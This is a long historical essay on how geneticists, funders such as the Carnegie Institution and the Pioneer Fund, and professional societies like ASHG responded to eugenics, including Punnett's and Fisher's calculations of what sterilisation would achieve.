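The next major critics were geneticists who accepted Mendelian inheritance. Thomas Hunt Morgan had led the work that located genes on chromosomes. He opens the chapter on human inheritance in his 1925 book, *Evolution and Genetics*, by accepting that many malformations are hereditary. But Allen shows from the same chapter that Morgan thought it "extravagant" to claim a single gene for feeblemindedness before anybody had defined the condition's limits or established how many different physical defects might produce it. Morgan added that a pedigree full of crime and drinking proves little about genes, since families also pass on their way of life.

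In 1916 Davenport used family pedigrees to trace the supposed inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by a poor diet. In 1919 he used them to explain the love of the sea in naval officers' families as a recessive trait.

Herbert Spencer Jennings, a zoologist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked the doctrine of unit characters, which held that one gene determines each trait. He argued that many genes affect each trait and that the same genes produce different results in different conditions. In 1924 he declared the doctrine dead, and he thought that well-informed geneticists had abandoned it ten or fifteen years earlier. He also sent Congress written evidence against Laughlin's claims about immigrants, but Congress restricted immigration in 1924.

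In psychology, the dispute was about the army intelligence tests. Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist, found in 1923 that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, and concluded that the quality of immigrants had been falling for decades. The journalist Walter Lippmann pointed out that scores correlated much more closely with years of schooling. Lippmann knew this did not prove that schooling raises scores, but Brigham had not even compared scores with schooling.

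Much of the criticism came late or in private. In 1915 Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association because it claimed more than it could justify, but he did so in a letter to Davenport and didn't publish his objections until ten years later. Other doubters also raised their objections only in letters. Allen argues that the public meanwhile came to think geneticists approved of eugenics.

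### Punnett's 8,000 years

Critics rejected the single-gene theory of feeblemindedness. In 1917 Reginald Punnett, the Cambridge geneticist and eugenicist, started from the assumption that the theory was true and consulted the mathematician G. H. Hardy about how quickly sterilisation or segregation would reduce the number of feebleminded people. He used Edward East's estimate that 3 Americans in 1,000 were feebleminded.

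Suppose that a gene has a harmless version, A, and a harmful version, a, and that only people with two copies of a are affected. Let *q* be the share of all copies in the population that are a. If people mate at random, the Hardy–Weinberg rule, which *Century of Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium* sets out, gives the share of each type of person:

- (1 − *q*)² have two copies of A.
- 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one of each and are healthy carriers.
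- *q*² have two copies of a and are affected.

Now suppose that no affected person ever has children. The next generation descends only from the other two types, and among their genes the share of a is

*q*(1 − *q*) / [(1 − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] = *q* / (1 + *q*)

Repeating this step for *n* generations gives

*q*(*n*) = *q*(0) / (1 + *n*·*q*(0))

An incidence of 3 in 1,000 means that *q*(0)² = 0.003, so *q*(0) is about 0.0548. To bring the incidence down to 1 in 100,000, *q* must fall to about 0.00316. The number of generations needed, *n*, is 1/0.00316 − 1/0.0548, or about 298. Punnett gave "something over 250 generations, or about 8000 years". His figures imply 32 years per generation, so 298 generations would take about 9,500 years.

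| Generations without affected parents | Affected people per 100,000 | Fall since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% |
| 1 | 270 | 10% |
| 3 | 221 | 26% |
| 10 | 125 | 58% |
| 50 | 21 | 93% |
| 100 | 7 | 98% |
| 298 | 1 | 99.7% |

Progress is slow because of the healthy carriers East had pointed out. At the start, about one person in ten is a carrier, or roughly 35 carriers for every affected person. Affected people have only about 5 per cent of the harmful genes, and this share shrinks as the condition becomes rarer.

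Punnett still called a world without the feebleminded a "most desirable goal", and said that somebody would have to find another way to reach it. Like East, he suspected that the condition was not fully recessive, in which case a test might one day detect carriers. He proposed to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction, which on his own figures meant interfering with a tenth of the population.

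Opponents of sterilisation quoted the calculation but ignored the proposal. *Defective data*, a history of the British sterilisation campaign (Aylward and McGuire, 2025), reports that the Central Association for Mental Welfare used Punnett's figures in its pamphlets and that speakers cited them in a 1923 debate at the British Medical Association.

### Fisher's reply

Ronald Fisher, a statistician and a founder of modern population genetics, answered Punnett in the *Eugenics Review* in 1924. He first used the same model to give the reduction in incidence per generation, where Punnett had counted the generations needed for each tenfold reduction. If 1 person in 100 is affected at the start, the incidence falls by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by more than 40 per cent in three.

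The starting frequency matters a good deal, because selection works faster against a common condition. In *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, the disputed article in *Heredity*, Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) report that Fisher also used Punnett's estimate of 3 in 1,000 and put the reduction at "over 11%", slightly above the 10 per cent in the table.

Fisher then rejected two of Punnett's assumptions. One was random mating. Fisher thought that people mostly married within their social class and that the feebleminded sank to the lowest one. They would therefore often have children with each other, a pattern geneticists call assortative mating. Such couples would have only affected children, so the more of them there were, the more cases sterilisation would prevent. Fisher's evidence for this concentration came from Goddard, whose methods Pearson's laboratory had attacked ten years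 earlier.

He also thought it "extremely rash" to assume that only one important gene was involved. Several genes might each cause feeblemindedness on their own, and many others might determine the outcome in borderline cases. This was better genetics than Punnett's, but not all of it helped Fisher's case. If ten separate recessive genes each caused a tenth of the cases and mating were random, preventing affected people from having children would cut the incidence by only about 3 per cent in the first generation, because each gene would be rarer and a larger share of its copies would be in unaffected carriers. Fisher's optimism depended mainly on assortative mating.

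The Eugenics Society distributed thousands of copies of Fisher's article. In 1930 the society's president, Sir Bernard Mallet, asked him for a longer pamphlet for doctors, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", preferably with a formula or two. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929), a presidential address to a Bristol medical society, had already credited Fisher with estimating a probable fall of one third in the first generation, about twice the figure in his article.

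Doctors who worked in institutions lowered the estimate. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, estimated that only about 5 per cent of people certified as "mentally deficient" had certified parents. If so, sterilising every certified person could prevent at most about one case in twenty, whatever a mathematical model predicted, and a voluntary scheme would prevent fewer. In July 1930 Mallet called Fisher's figure "one of the chief weapons at our disposal". By October, Fisher observed that most members of the campaign's committee would be afraid to mention it. The figure did not appear in the next edition of their pamphlet.

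The sterilisation campaign continued without the number. After Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89, the Eugenics Society argued that rich people could already buy the operation privately and that poor people deserved the same chance. It also widened its target from mental deficiency to include hereditary physical disabilities. Aylward and McGuire describe how its secretary, C. P. Blacker, arranged an operation for a Mr H, who had deformed hands and feet and whose sixth child had the same condition. Members of the society's council paid for it, and Blacker publicised Mr H's letters. Mr H had wanted the operation and favoured the society's proposals, so his case avoided the objection that "mentally deficient" people could not give real consent.

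### Penrose and the Colchester Survey

Lionel Penrose came to genetics from psychology and medicine. In 1931 he became research officer at an institution in Colchester for people with mental disabilities, and in 1938 he published the Colchester Survey, a clinical and genetic study of 1,280 cases. Penrose examined individual patients and their families, whereas earlier authors had mostly argued about how feeblemindedness was inherited. He found a great variety of causes, some genetic, some environmental and many mixed, so no single calculation could predict what sterilisation would achieve.

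Penrose also undermined the association between mental disability and poverty. *Reception of Lionel Penrose's Study on "Mental Deficiency" in 1930s Britain* notes that he observed affected children were also born to parents of the highest social standing. He accepted data suggesting that milder disability was more common among the poor, but proposed that their surroundings might explain this. He recommended better education, psychotherapy and, for patients with thyroid deficiency, gland extract.

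He later used one of Fisher's own methods against eugenics. In 1918 Fisher had shown how to divide a trait's variance, a measure of how widely people differ in it, by cause. Part comes from additive genes, each of which raises or lowers the trait by a fixed amount, part from dominance, where one version of a gene masks another, and the rest from the environment. Geneticists can estimate these parts because each cause produces a different pattern of resemblance between relatives. Fisher had used the method to argue that the environment mattered very little, and that only a change in who had children could therefore improve a population permanently.

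Penrose applied the method to intelligence. If additive genes explained all the variation and people mated at random, the correlation between parents and children would be 0.5, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. But spouses tend to resemble each other, which raises the prediction to (1 + *m*)/2, where *m* is the correlation between spouses. If *m* were 0.5, for instance, the predicted correlation would be 0.75. The observed correlations were close to 0.5, which Penrose judged "nowhere near what would be expected" if additive genes were the whole explanation.

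In that example, additive genes could account for at most two thirds of the variance. The true share would be lower if relatives also resemble each other because they live in the same home, as Penrose thought they do. Dominance could explain part of the gap, but he noted that most geneticists believed the common genes behind normal variation were additive.

He concluded that a slight improvement in the environment within one generation could easily outweigh the effect of different birth rates on the population's genes. This showed that family correlations were much weaker evidence for eugenic selection than Fisher had supposed, though not that genes were unimportant, since even half the variance is a large share. Bodmer and colleagues add that later data also failed to support the simple inverse relation between intelligence and fertility that Fisher's fear of decline depended on.

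Penrose (1946) used the same kind of argument about single genes in *Phenylketonuria*, his inaugural lecture at University College London on a metabolic disorder that causes severe mental disability. Phenylketonuria follows the recessive pattern that Goddard claimed for feeblemindedness as a whole. Yet doctors later learned to prevent the disability with a special diet, so even a wholly genetic cause did not make sterilisation the obvious remedy.

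### Ludmerer and later historians

Some evidence supports Ludmerer's view. Goddard and Brigham withdrew their claims about the genetic basis of mental ability and of national differences in test scores. Younger American eugenicists, such as Frederick Osborn, distanced themselves from the crude racism of the older generation. Allen thinks criticism may have influenced foundations most, since the Carnegie Institution asked scientists to review the Eugenics Record Office before it stopped funding the office.

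The dates fit this explanation less well. Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* states that by 1910 the Hardy–Weinberg model had shown that sterilisation would never appreciably reduce mental deficiency. The model alone cannot show this, because it describes a population without selection. Someone had to calculate the effect of sterilisation separately, and whether a fall of 10 per cent in a generation is appreciable depends on what one is willing to do to achieve it. In any case, most of the American sterilisation laws came after 1910, and several states kept sterilising people long after Morgan, Jennings and Penrose had published their criticisms.

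Genetics alone did not defeat the British bill either. Labour members cast 130 of the 167 votes against it, and one stated objection was that the people concerned could not give informed consent. The next year the government appointed a committee, including Fisher, to study sterilisation. The committee opposed compulsion but unanimously recommended legalising voluntary sterilisation, which Parliament never did. Allen adds that the Depression may also have hurt eugenics by reducing donations and showing that respectable people could become poor through no fault in their heredity.

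Historians who wrote after Ludmerer have therefore put more weight on how eugenicists adapted. Aylward and colleagues argue that new genetic knowledge sometimes weakened eugenic proposals and sometimes gave eugenicists better arguments. For example, the discovery that many genes can influence a single trait had embarrassed Davenport, but in *Genetics, Medicine, And Practical Eugenics* (1948), the psychiatrist Eliot Slater considered such traits far more important for practical eugenics than those caused by single genes. He had a point, since farmers had long improved crops and livestock by selecting for complex traits, and the methods of Fisher and Haldane had made this selection more effective.

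The later historians have the stronger case, although Ludmerer's critics can exaggerate too. It mattered that Davenport's pedigrees lost their authority and that campaigners could no longer promise a 17 per cent reduction. But evidence about heredity could not refute the judgement that certain people ought not to be born, and many critics of eugenics, including Muller, shared that judgement. Heron, Punnett and Fisher corrected other people's errors to help eugenics succeed.

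Many left-wing critics of eugenics also kept its aim of genetic improvement. In 1939, 23 leading geneticists, including Haldane, Muller and Lancelot Hogben, signed a statement later known as the Geneticists' Manifesto. They said that effective genetic improvement required a more equal society and that, as far as genetics was concerned, relatively few generations could raise the average person nearly to the level of the best individuals then living.

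Fisher also kept his eugenic views. He left the Eugenics Society's council in 1941 because he thought the society ignored scientific advice. After the war, he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a German geneticist who had supported Nazi racial policy. In it he said that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German stock, especially by the "elimination of manifest defectives". Bodmer and colleagues argue that he cannot have meant killing, because he had always insisted that sterilisation be voluntary. Even if they are right, thirty years of progress in genetics, much of it his own, had not changed what he wanted genetics to achieve.

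Unlike the others, Penrose rejected the aim of eugenics. He denied that any group of experts could decide which traits were desirable, and in 1949 he told the Eugenics Society that if fitness meant having children, then "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory". In 1951 Blacker wrote that Penrose's pronouncements were "just about our most serious problem". By then Penrose held Fisher's former chair at University College London. The position let him redirect the Galton Laboratory towards medical genetics and eventually remove the word "eugenics" from the names of its journal and department.

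## Funders that withdrew and funders that stepped in

Penrose could redirect the Galton Laboratory because he held its chair. At Cold Spring Harbor, the people in charge of eugenics did not want such a change, so the decision fell to their funder. Funders can stop work that outside reviewers have found worthless or sustain work that most of a field rejects, and American funders did both at almost the same time. The Carnegie Institution closed the Eugenics Record Office at the end of 1939. By then Harry Laughlin, who ran the office, had been president of the Pioneer Fund, a new eugenic foundation, for more than two years.

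### How Carnegie closed the Eugenics Record Office

The office's first patron, Mrs Harriman, gave it to the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a privately endowed research organisation, in January 1918. DNALC's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office*, an administrative history from about the time the office closed, puts the accompanying endowment at $500,000. Heron had published a detailed list of faults in the office's data in 1913, more than four years before Carnegie accepted the gift. Arizona State University's *The Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (1910–1939)* names Carnegie as the main funder from then on, with Rockefeller and Kellogg among the other donors.

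Carnegie kept paying Laughlin while he supplied Congress with figures about immigrants. Allen explains in *Flaws in Eugenics Research* how Laughlin exaggerated the share of southern and eastern Europeans in prisons and mental institutions. He counted inmates in 1921, mainly in the northeastern states where these immigrants were concentrated, but took the immigrants' share of the general population from the 1910 national census, when there were far fewer of them. Suppose a group made up 5 per cent of the country in 1910, and 8 per cent of both the people and the inmates in the northeast in 1921. Laughlin's method would make the group look 60 per cent over-represented, although its members were no more likely than their neighbours to be in an institution.

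Carnegie's directors grew embarrassed by the office, but their president, John C. Merriam, called himself "one of the vigorous supporters of eugenics". He was also an ally of Madison Grant, the lawyer who wrote *The Passing of the Great Race*. According to *Defending the Master Race* (Spiro, 2008), Merriam delayed closing the office for a decade by appointing one committee after another to investigate it. In 1934, Carnegie's genetics department still credited the office with leading the way to modern human genetics, and called this "merely a fact of history" (Carnegie Institution of Washington, 1934).

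Accounts differ on when the committees reported. Allen dates two visits to 1930 and 1937. *Statement on Eugenics Research* (Isaacs, 2020), an apology by Carnegie's president for the institution's part in eugenics, dates the decisive review to 1935. The archives support 1935. The catalogue entry for *Letter (copy) from Dr. L. C. Dunn* (1935) shows that Dunn, a geneticist at Columbia University, wrote to Merriam as a member of the Advisory Committee on 3 July that year. Merriam often appointed committees, so other visits are likely, and Truman State University holds memoranda for the committee that its archivists tentatively date to 1938 or 1939. But the main outside review had taken place by the summer of 1935.

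The 1935 committee, chaired by the archaeologist A. V. Kidder, found the records unsuitable for studying human genetics and recommended that the office stop campaigning for sterilisation and immigration restriction. One of the visiting committees objected that usually only a person's close friends could know traits such as "self respect" or "holding a grudge". Even hair form and eye colour became "relatively worthless items of genetic data" when an untrained observer recorded them. The reviewers also complained that hardly anybody used the files, judging by the number of publications based on them, and called the office's indexing system "futile".

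Dunn's own advice was gentler than the committee's findings suggest. In his letter, he praised the archives as a pioneering effort, begun before hospitals tried to keep family histories, and considered them the only unique part of the laboratory. He thought university laboratories could probably achieve much the same results if Carnegie was not committed as an institution to research on human heredity. If it was, he saw no special advantage in doing the work at Cold Spring Harbor, where living conditions and social life had always been a problem for scientists. After a recent visit to Germany, he also warned Merriam that the government there had written incomplete knowledge into law and cut off the means of correcting it.

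Other scientists reached similar conclusions. In 1936 a committee of the American Neurological Association, whose members included the neurologist Abraham Myerson, declared much of the Cold Spring Harbor work on mental illness invalid because the researchers had never properly defined the conditions they traced. Carnegie kept Laughlin in his post for three more years, even though the University of Heidelberg, then under Nazi control, gave him an honorary degree that same year. He thanked the dean of medicine for the "high honor" in *Letter from Dr. Harry H. Laughlin to Dr. Carl Schneider*.

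The delay ended when Vannevar Bush, an engineer, succeeded Merriam as Carnegie's president on 1 January 1939 (Carnegie Institution of Washington, *Carnegie Year Book 37*). Bush pressed Laughlin to retire. Laughlin had epilepsy, one of the conditions his model law listed as grounds for sterilisation, and in 1937 he had crashed his car into Long Island Sound during a seizure. His health gave Bush a reason to remove him that did not require Bush to judge eugenics publicly. The institution renamed the office the Genetics Record Office in July 1939 and ended its funding on 31 December.

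Laughlin had looked for a way to continue. He sketched a new institution in *Proposed Clinic of Human Heredity*, a confidential plan addressed to Bush. James G. Eddy, a Seattle businessman who had founded a tree-breeding institute, had requested the plan, which was meant as a basis for negotiations with Carnegie. Eddy's interest did not save the office, perhaps because he wanted Carnegie as a partner and Bush wanted to drop the subject.

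The process took 26 years from Heron's pamphlet and more than four from Dunn's letter. Merriam's sympathies explain part of the delay, and the form of the funding probably mattered too. The office was a unit inside Carnegie with its own endowment, so it never had to compete with other projects for renewal, and its critics had no regular chance to be heard.

The closure was also less complete than its date suggests. SNAC's archival directory entry *Eugenics Record Office* describes the office as active until 1944, and Isaacs says Carnegie had wound down all its eugenics-related research by that year. The records then went to the University of Minnesota's Dight Institute for human genetics, which was named after a physician who had campaigned for eugenics and left the university his estate. Carnegie's decision had no effect on the state sterilisation boards, which did not depend on its money.

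### The Rockefeller Foundation in Germany

Jewish Currents' *American Eugenics and German Nazism* reports that the Rockefeller Foundation gave sizeable sums to three German institutes with a eugenic focus, from the 1920s until well into the Nazi period. These were the Kaiser Wilhelm institutes for psychiatry, anthropology and brain research. Ernst Rüdin, who led the psychiatric institute in Munich, co-wrote the official commentary on the Nazi sterilisation law of 1933.

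During the 1930s the Rockefeller Foundation moved much of its biological funding elsewhere. Warren Weaver, who took charge of its natural sciences programme in 1932, paid physicists and chemists to study how living cells work, and in 1938 he named the new field "molecular biology". The foundation did not base this change on a public finding against eugenics, as Carnegie could have done with its reviewers' reports. In his early plans, Weaver even asked whether genetics might become sound enough to breed superior people. The programme produced much good science, which was less useful to eugenicists because it dealt with molecules and microbes. But a funder that just loses interest leaves no explanation for later funders to learn from. In 2021 the foundation's president, Rajiv Shah, acknowledged its role in eugenics and said it was examining that history.

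An earlier withdrawal probably would not have stopped the German institutes, because by 1933 they had a government that wanted their work and could pay for it. But withdrawing earlier might have denied them some prestige, since foreign grants helped them present their research as ordinary international science.

### The Pioneer Fund

Wickliffe Draper, the heir to a textile-machinery fortune, founded the Pioneer Fund in New York in 1937. He had previously supported the Immigration Restriction League, which lost 70 per cent of its contributions after Congress restricted immigration in 1924 and survived only because of his gifts. In 1937 he decided, without consulting any reviewers, that the league was a bad investment, and he moved his support, and $50,000, to the new fund. With no other funder, the league soon faded away.

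The fund's charter committed it to research on "heredity and eugenics" and "the problems of race betterment". *The American Breed* (Lombardo, 2002) traces the fund's origins through letters and board minutes. Laughlin had arranged for Draper to attend a Nazi population conference in Berlin in 1935, and Draper made him the fund's first president. Its first project offered army aviators, whom the directors considered eugenically superior, an incentive to have more children. The fund also helped circulate *Erbkrank*, a Nazi propaganda film that contrasted disabled people in a luxurious asylum with healthy children in slums. Kühl (1994) writes in *The Nazi Connection* that American eugenicists used the film to teach high-school students that sterilisation was necessary.

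Laughlin was still running the Record Office on Carnegie's payroll when he became president of Draper's foundation. Carnegie took four years to act on the 1935 review. If it had acted immediately, Laughlin would have lost his laboratory before Draper had a foundation for him to run.

After the war the fund became known for its grants to hereditarian researchers. Recipients included the physicist William Shockley, who proposed paying people with low test scores to be sterilised, and Arthur Jensen, an educational psychologist at Berkeley who argued that genes probably explained part of the gap in average scores between Black and white Americans. The Canadian psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, who claimed that evolution had made races differ in intelligence and behaviour, received grants for many years and became the fund's president in 2002. The British psychologist Richard Lynn received money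 from the fund and wrote its history.

The fund's defenders argue that it paid for research on legitimate questions that public agencies and other foundations avoided for fear of controversy. They add that it did not tell researchers what to find, and that the founders' opinions in 1937 cannot make a later measurement false. Their best example is the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, in which the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his team tested identical twins who had grown up in different homes and found that their scores were strongly correlated. Research without Pioneer money also shows a substantial genetic influence on differences between individuals, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the Minnesota results because of who paid for them.

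Other grants are harder to defend in this way. Twin studies do not support Rushton's claims about races, because heritability within groups does not show why groups differ. The fund also lacked independent scrutiny that could have separated its sound projects from its weak ones. People who had taken its money later ran it and wrote its history. Rushton published a long defence of the fund, and Lombardo replied in *Pioneer's big lie* that Rushton had cited few original documents and nothing from the archive he controlled. Rushton had relied instead, Lombardo wrote, on Lynn's book, which the fund had paid for. Lombardo weakened his reply by likening the fund's defence to Hitler's propaganda technique, when the documents were evidence enough. *Toward a Racial Abyss*, a study of Draper based partly on the American Eugenics Society's papers, also concludes that people central to the fund had smoothed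 over its early history.

Universities could not easily block Pioneer Fund grants. In 1990 the University of Delaware barred its staff, including the educational psychologist Linda Gottfredson, from accepting them. An arbitrator found that the university had violated academic freedom by judging the content of the research, and Gottfredson could accept the grants again. The ruling protects researchers from administrators who dislike their conclusions, but it also allows a donor to fund a research programme at a university that objects to it.

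In October 2024 the *Guardian* and the campaign group Hope not Hate reported that a newer body, the Human Diversity Foundation, had taken over much of the fund's role. Emil Kirkegaard, a Danish writer on race and intelligence, led the foundation's research, and it published the magazine *Aporia*. The reporters identified the technology entrepreneur Andrew Conru as its main backer and said he had given it more than a million dollars. Conru said that the foundation had departed from the non-partisan research he meant to support, and he cut his ties with it. The journalists got a funder to withdraw in a few months, whereas Carnegie's reviewers took years, but they persuaded only one donor, and the foundation's supporters could look for another.

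### Do sponsors change results?

The defenders say the fund never told anybody what to find, but that would matter less if sponsors could influence results without giving orders. The best general evidence comes from medicine, where many studies address the same kind of question and name their sponsors. In 2017 Andreas Lundh, Joel Lexchin and colleagues published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence. The review collected 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

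The reviewers pooled the comparisons as ratios. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was equally common in both groups.

| What the reviewers compared | Industry-sponsored studies relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
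| Agreement between results and conclusions | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If half of the independently sponsored studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 per cent of the industry-sponsored ones did. Conclusions also matched results less often in industry-sponsored studies, so some of the bias arose when people wrote up their findings. The estimate for harms comes from only four papers, and its confidence interval is too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

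Industry studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which keeps participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment, so poor methods did not explain the gap. A company can run a rigorous trial and still gain an advantage by testing its drug against a weak competitor or at a dose that favours it. Companies can also choose researchers whose methods already suit them, as they did in Holman and Bruner's heart-drug case.

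The studies in the review were not randomly assigned to sponsors, so companies may get more favourable results partly because they test products that earlier research has shown to be promising. The reviewers also could not combine the sizes of the treatment effects, because the papers reported them too differently. And "favourable" is harder to define in research on intelligence than in drug research, where a company knows which result will make it money. We therefore cannot use the figures to estimate how much Pioneer money skewed hereditarian research, but they do show that competent methods and sincere researchers are not enough to rule out a sponsor's influence. This undermines the argument that a funder is harmless so long as it leaves its grantees alone.

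### When withdrawal works

Carnegie could close the Record Office because no other donor was ready to pay for it. The Immigration Restriction League collapsed for the same reason when Draper left. By contrast, the German institutes had state support, and hereditarian psychologists had Draper's endowment. When a field has several independent sources of money, one funder's withdrawal mostly changes who pays, though it may also change the kind of researchers who remain. As respectable scientists left the Eugenics Research Association in the 1930s, its annual meetings filled with amateurs and fascist sympathisers. Its last president was C. M. Goethe, the banker who two decades later paid for Curt Stern's fund at the American Society of Human Genetics.

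A laboratory's main funder can close it by withdrawing, whether its work is sound or not, and an AI safety group that depends on one foundation's grants runs the same risk. Outside reviewers are the main safeguard. Dunn was useful to Carnegie because he was a geneticist who neither worked for the office nor shared its programme, and he could distinguish the family records, which might have some value, from the propaganda. But the reviewers could only advise, and Merriam decided when to convene them and what to do with their reports. The office therefore stayed open in 1935 and was closed on the same evidence in 1939, under a president who had no attachment to eugenics.

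## Membership rules and official neutrality in professional societies

Foundations influence what a field can afford to study, but its professional societies have more say over who counts as a respectable member of it. Societies have four powers that they could have used against eugenics:

- They admit members and can expel them.
- They choose presidents and other officers.
- They give people platforms and prizes.
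- They make official statements on behalf of the field.

The main genetics societies in Britain and the United States used hardly any of these powers against eugenics. For decades they avoided official statements on race and eugenics and called this neutrality, but they kept electing eugenicists as presidents.

### Presidents and prizes at the American Society of Human Genetics

The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) was meant to restore the field's credibility, but nine of its presidents also served as presidents or directors of the American Eugenics Society at some point before 1972. Laurence Snyder, Clarence Oliver and Bentley Glass held both roles at the same time. In its report on its own history, ASHG found no official act that directly helped the eugenics movement, but also no record of a strong stand against admitting eugenicists or giving them a platform.

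A rule against officers of the eugenics society would have worked poorly. By the 1960s the society had shrunk to about 400 members, mostly from science and medicine, and had moved away from eugenics based on race and class, though it still supported population control that was sometimes coercive. Glass was one of its directors, but he supported desegregation and rejected claims that Black people were inferior. The rule would have excluded him but admitted Curt Stern and Madge Macklin, ASHG's presidents in 1957 and 1959, who were not among the nine. Stern thought that people with "serious hereditary defects" who ignored advice not to have children should be confined or sterilised against their will. Macklin regarded people with hereditary physical disabilities as a threat to public health and suggested sterilising them.

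A membership test based on beliefs would have excluded Stern and Macklin, as well as Franz Kallmann, president in 1952, who wanted compulsory sterilisation for people with schizophrenia and even their healthy relatives. But the members who applied the test would have been the same people who elected these presidents. A rule about conduct would have been easier to defend. Claude Nash Herndon performed involuntary sterilisations for North Carolina, and a society could have forbidden members to operate on people without their consent, whatever those members believed about heredity.

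Herndon also helped persuade ASHG to name its highest award after his mentor, William Allan, who had promoted sterilisation and complained about the cost of disabled children to the state. Many recipients had nothing to do with eugenics. One recipient, Patricia Jacobs, had published a paper in 1965 on men with an extra Y chromosome. Its title linked the condition to "aggressive behaviour", although the men in her study were less aggressive than others in the same institutions. People then used the paper to argue that criminality was genetic. In her Allan Award address in 1982, Jacobs said she should not have worded the title that way.

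### The Social Issues Committee

ASHG's leaders were much more careful about official statements. In 1964 they considered one on the "biological aspects of racial questions" but decided against it because they doubted members would agree and thought there was too little unbiased research.

Starting in 1966, William Shockley, a physicist who later received Pioneer Fund money, asked the National Academy of Sciences every year to study the supposed hereditary causes of poverty and crime among Black Americans. Geneticists answered him mostly as individuals. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* quotes a letter to an alumni magazine in which Stanford's genetics department called his argument a "pseudo-scientific justification for class and race prejudice". James Neel, a former president of the American Society of Human Genetics, refused to confront Shockley at an Academy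 meeting because he thought the spectacle would do little for science. The next year he led the Academy's statement against Shockley's claims.

ASHG set up a Social Issues Committee in 1967. Its leaders were annoyed that states had begun compulsory phenylketonuria testing of newborns without consulting geneticists, so the committee worked on screening and did not address race or intelligence. In July 1968 its members received draft recommendations from the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1968), who had signed the letter against Shockley.

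The American Society of Human Genetics' *Recommendations to the Society* (1968) explains why the committee thought the society should say little in public. The society existed mainly so that members could exchange scientific findings. A policy position would be "difficult to authenticate" as the members' considered view, and many of the questions called for wider expertise than geneticists had. The committee therefore proposed referring public issues to the National Academy of Sciences. A new standing committee would choose the topics and recommend experts, but would not issue public statements on its own initiative. Members could still speak in their own names.

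In 1969 Arthur Jensen argued that programmes such as Head Start had failed to raise children's IQ because differences in IQ were mostly inherited. The American Society of Human Genetics (ASHG) revived its lapsed committee in response. The agenda for that October included the question "Should Jensen report be considered by us?" According to minutes from ASHG (1970), the members spent much of a conference call the following March planning a symposium on prenatal diagnosis. They left the reply to Jensen to two geneticists, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer, who half a century later co-wrote the disputed article on Fisher.

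The ASHG committee issued no statement of its own because it "could not categorically state that Jensen is wrong". It did not need that much certainty to point out that heritability within groups does not explain the differences between them. Meanwhile, Jensen testified to Congress in 1970 alongside opponents of school integration, and segregationists cited his paper. ASHG offered legislators no official view to compare with his.

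The society was also silent on a question where the genetics was clear. Sickle cell disease is recessive, and carriers, who have sickle cell trait, seldom become ill. In the early 1970s, American states passed screening laws that confused the trait with the disease. Healthy carriers lost jobs and insurance, and the armed forces turned some away. Robert Murray, a geneticist at Howard University and a member of the committee, wrote to ASHG's president in 1972. He warned that if screening did harm, "we must share part of the responsibility unless we take an affirmative stand".

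Murray's complaint was hard to answer because screening was the subject the committee had chosen to work on. Other members also wanted the society to publish the majority's opinion. At the 1973 annual meeting, ASHG reorganised the committee so that it could take positions.

The new committee opposed sex tests for athletes and federal limits on what family-planning clinics could say about abortion. From the 1990s, ASHG campaigned for a law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers, which Congress passed in 2008. But ASHG remained cautious about race. *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, revived the argument that genes help explain racial gaps in test scores. A group of advisers on the ethics of genome research wrote a rebuttal. ASHG declined to endorse it, saying the book's methods were not well enough understood, though its journal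 later printed the rebuttal.

ASHG first issued a statement against eugenics in 1999, 51 years after its foundation and 26 years after the committee's reform. The statement deplored laws and other coercion that restrict, on genetic grounds, people's freedom to have children. It therefore condemned what Herndon had done in North Carolina but not Muller's voluntary breeding schemes. In 2018 ASHG denounced attempts to use genetics to support racial supremacy, and in 2020 it rejected political talk of "good genes". Smithsonian magazine's *Genetics Society Issues Apology for Ties to Eugenics and Racism* reports that the society apologised for its past in 2023. The 1973 reform allowed the society to speak publicly but did not make it address its own history, and few members were likely to object by the time it issued the later statements.

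### A ballot of American geneticists

The Genetics Society of America, a separate body with about 2,600 members, tried to find out whether geneticists agreed about race and intelligence. Serpico (2021), in *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy*, traces this attempt through letters and unpublished drafts. At a 1973 meeting, Harrison Echols of Berkeley presented a petition that harshly criticised hereditarians. Members thought the petition was too strong but asked for a committee to write an official statement.

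In January 1975 the Genetics Society of America sent the committee's draft statement to all its members. It argued that there was no convincing evidence of a genetic difference in intelligence between races, and that geneticists should speak out against the misuse of their science. Members could vote on each of the statement's four parts, with the option of being "against taking a stand". Within about two months 1,099 members had replied. Between 88 and 96 per cent agreed with each part, and at most 5 per cent opposed taking a stand.

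About 85 members also sent letters, many of them sharply critical. Some thought that a scientific society had no special competence in politics. Others thought the draft understated the evidence for genetic influence. John Turner, who sat on the committee, raised the moral objection that if geneticists say discrimination is wrong because races do not differ genetically, they imply that it would be right if races did differ.

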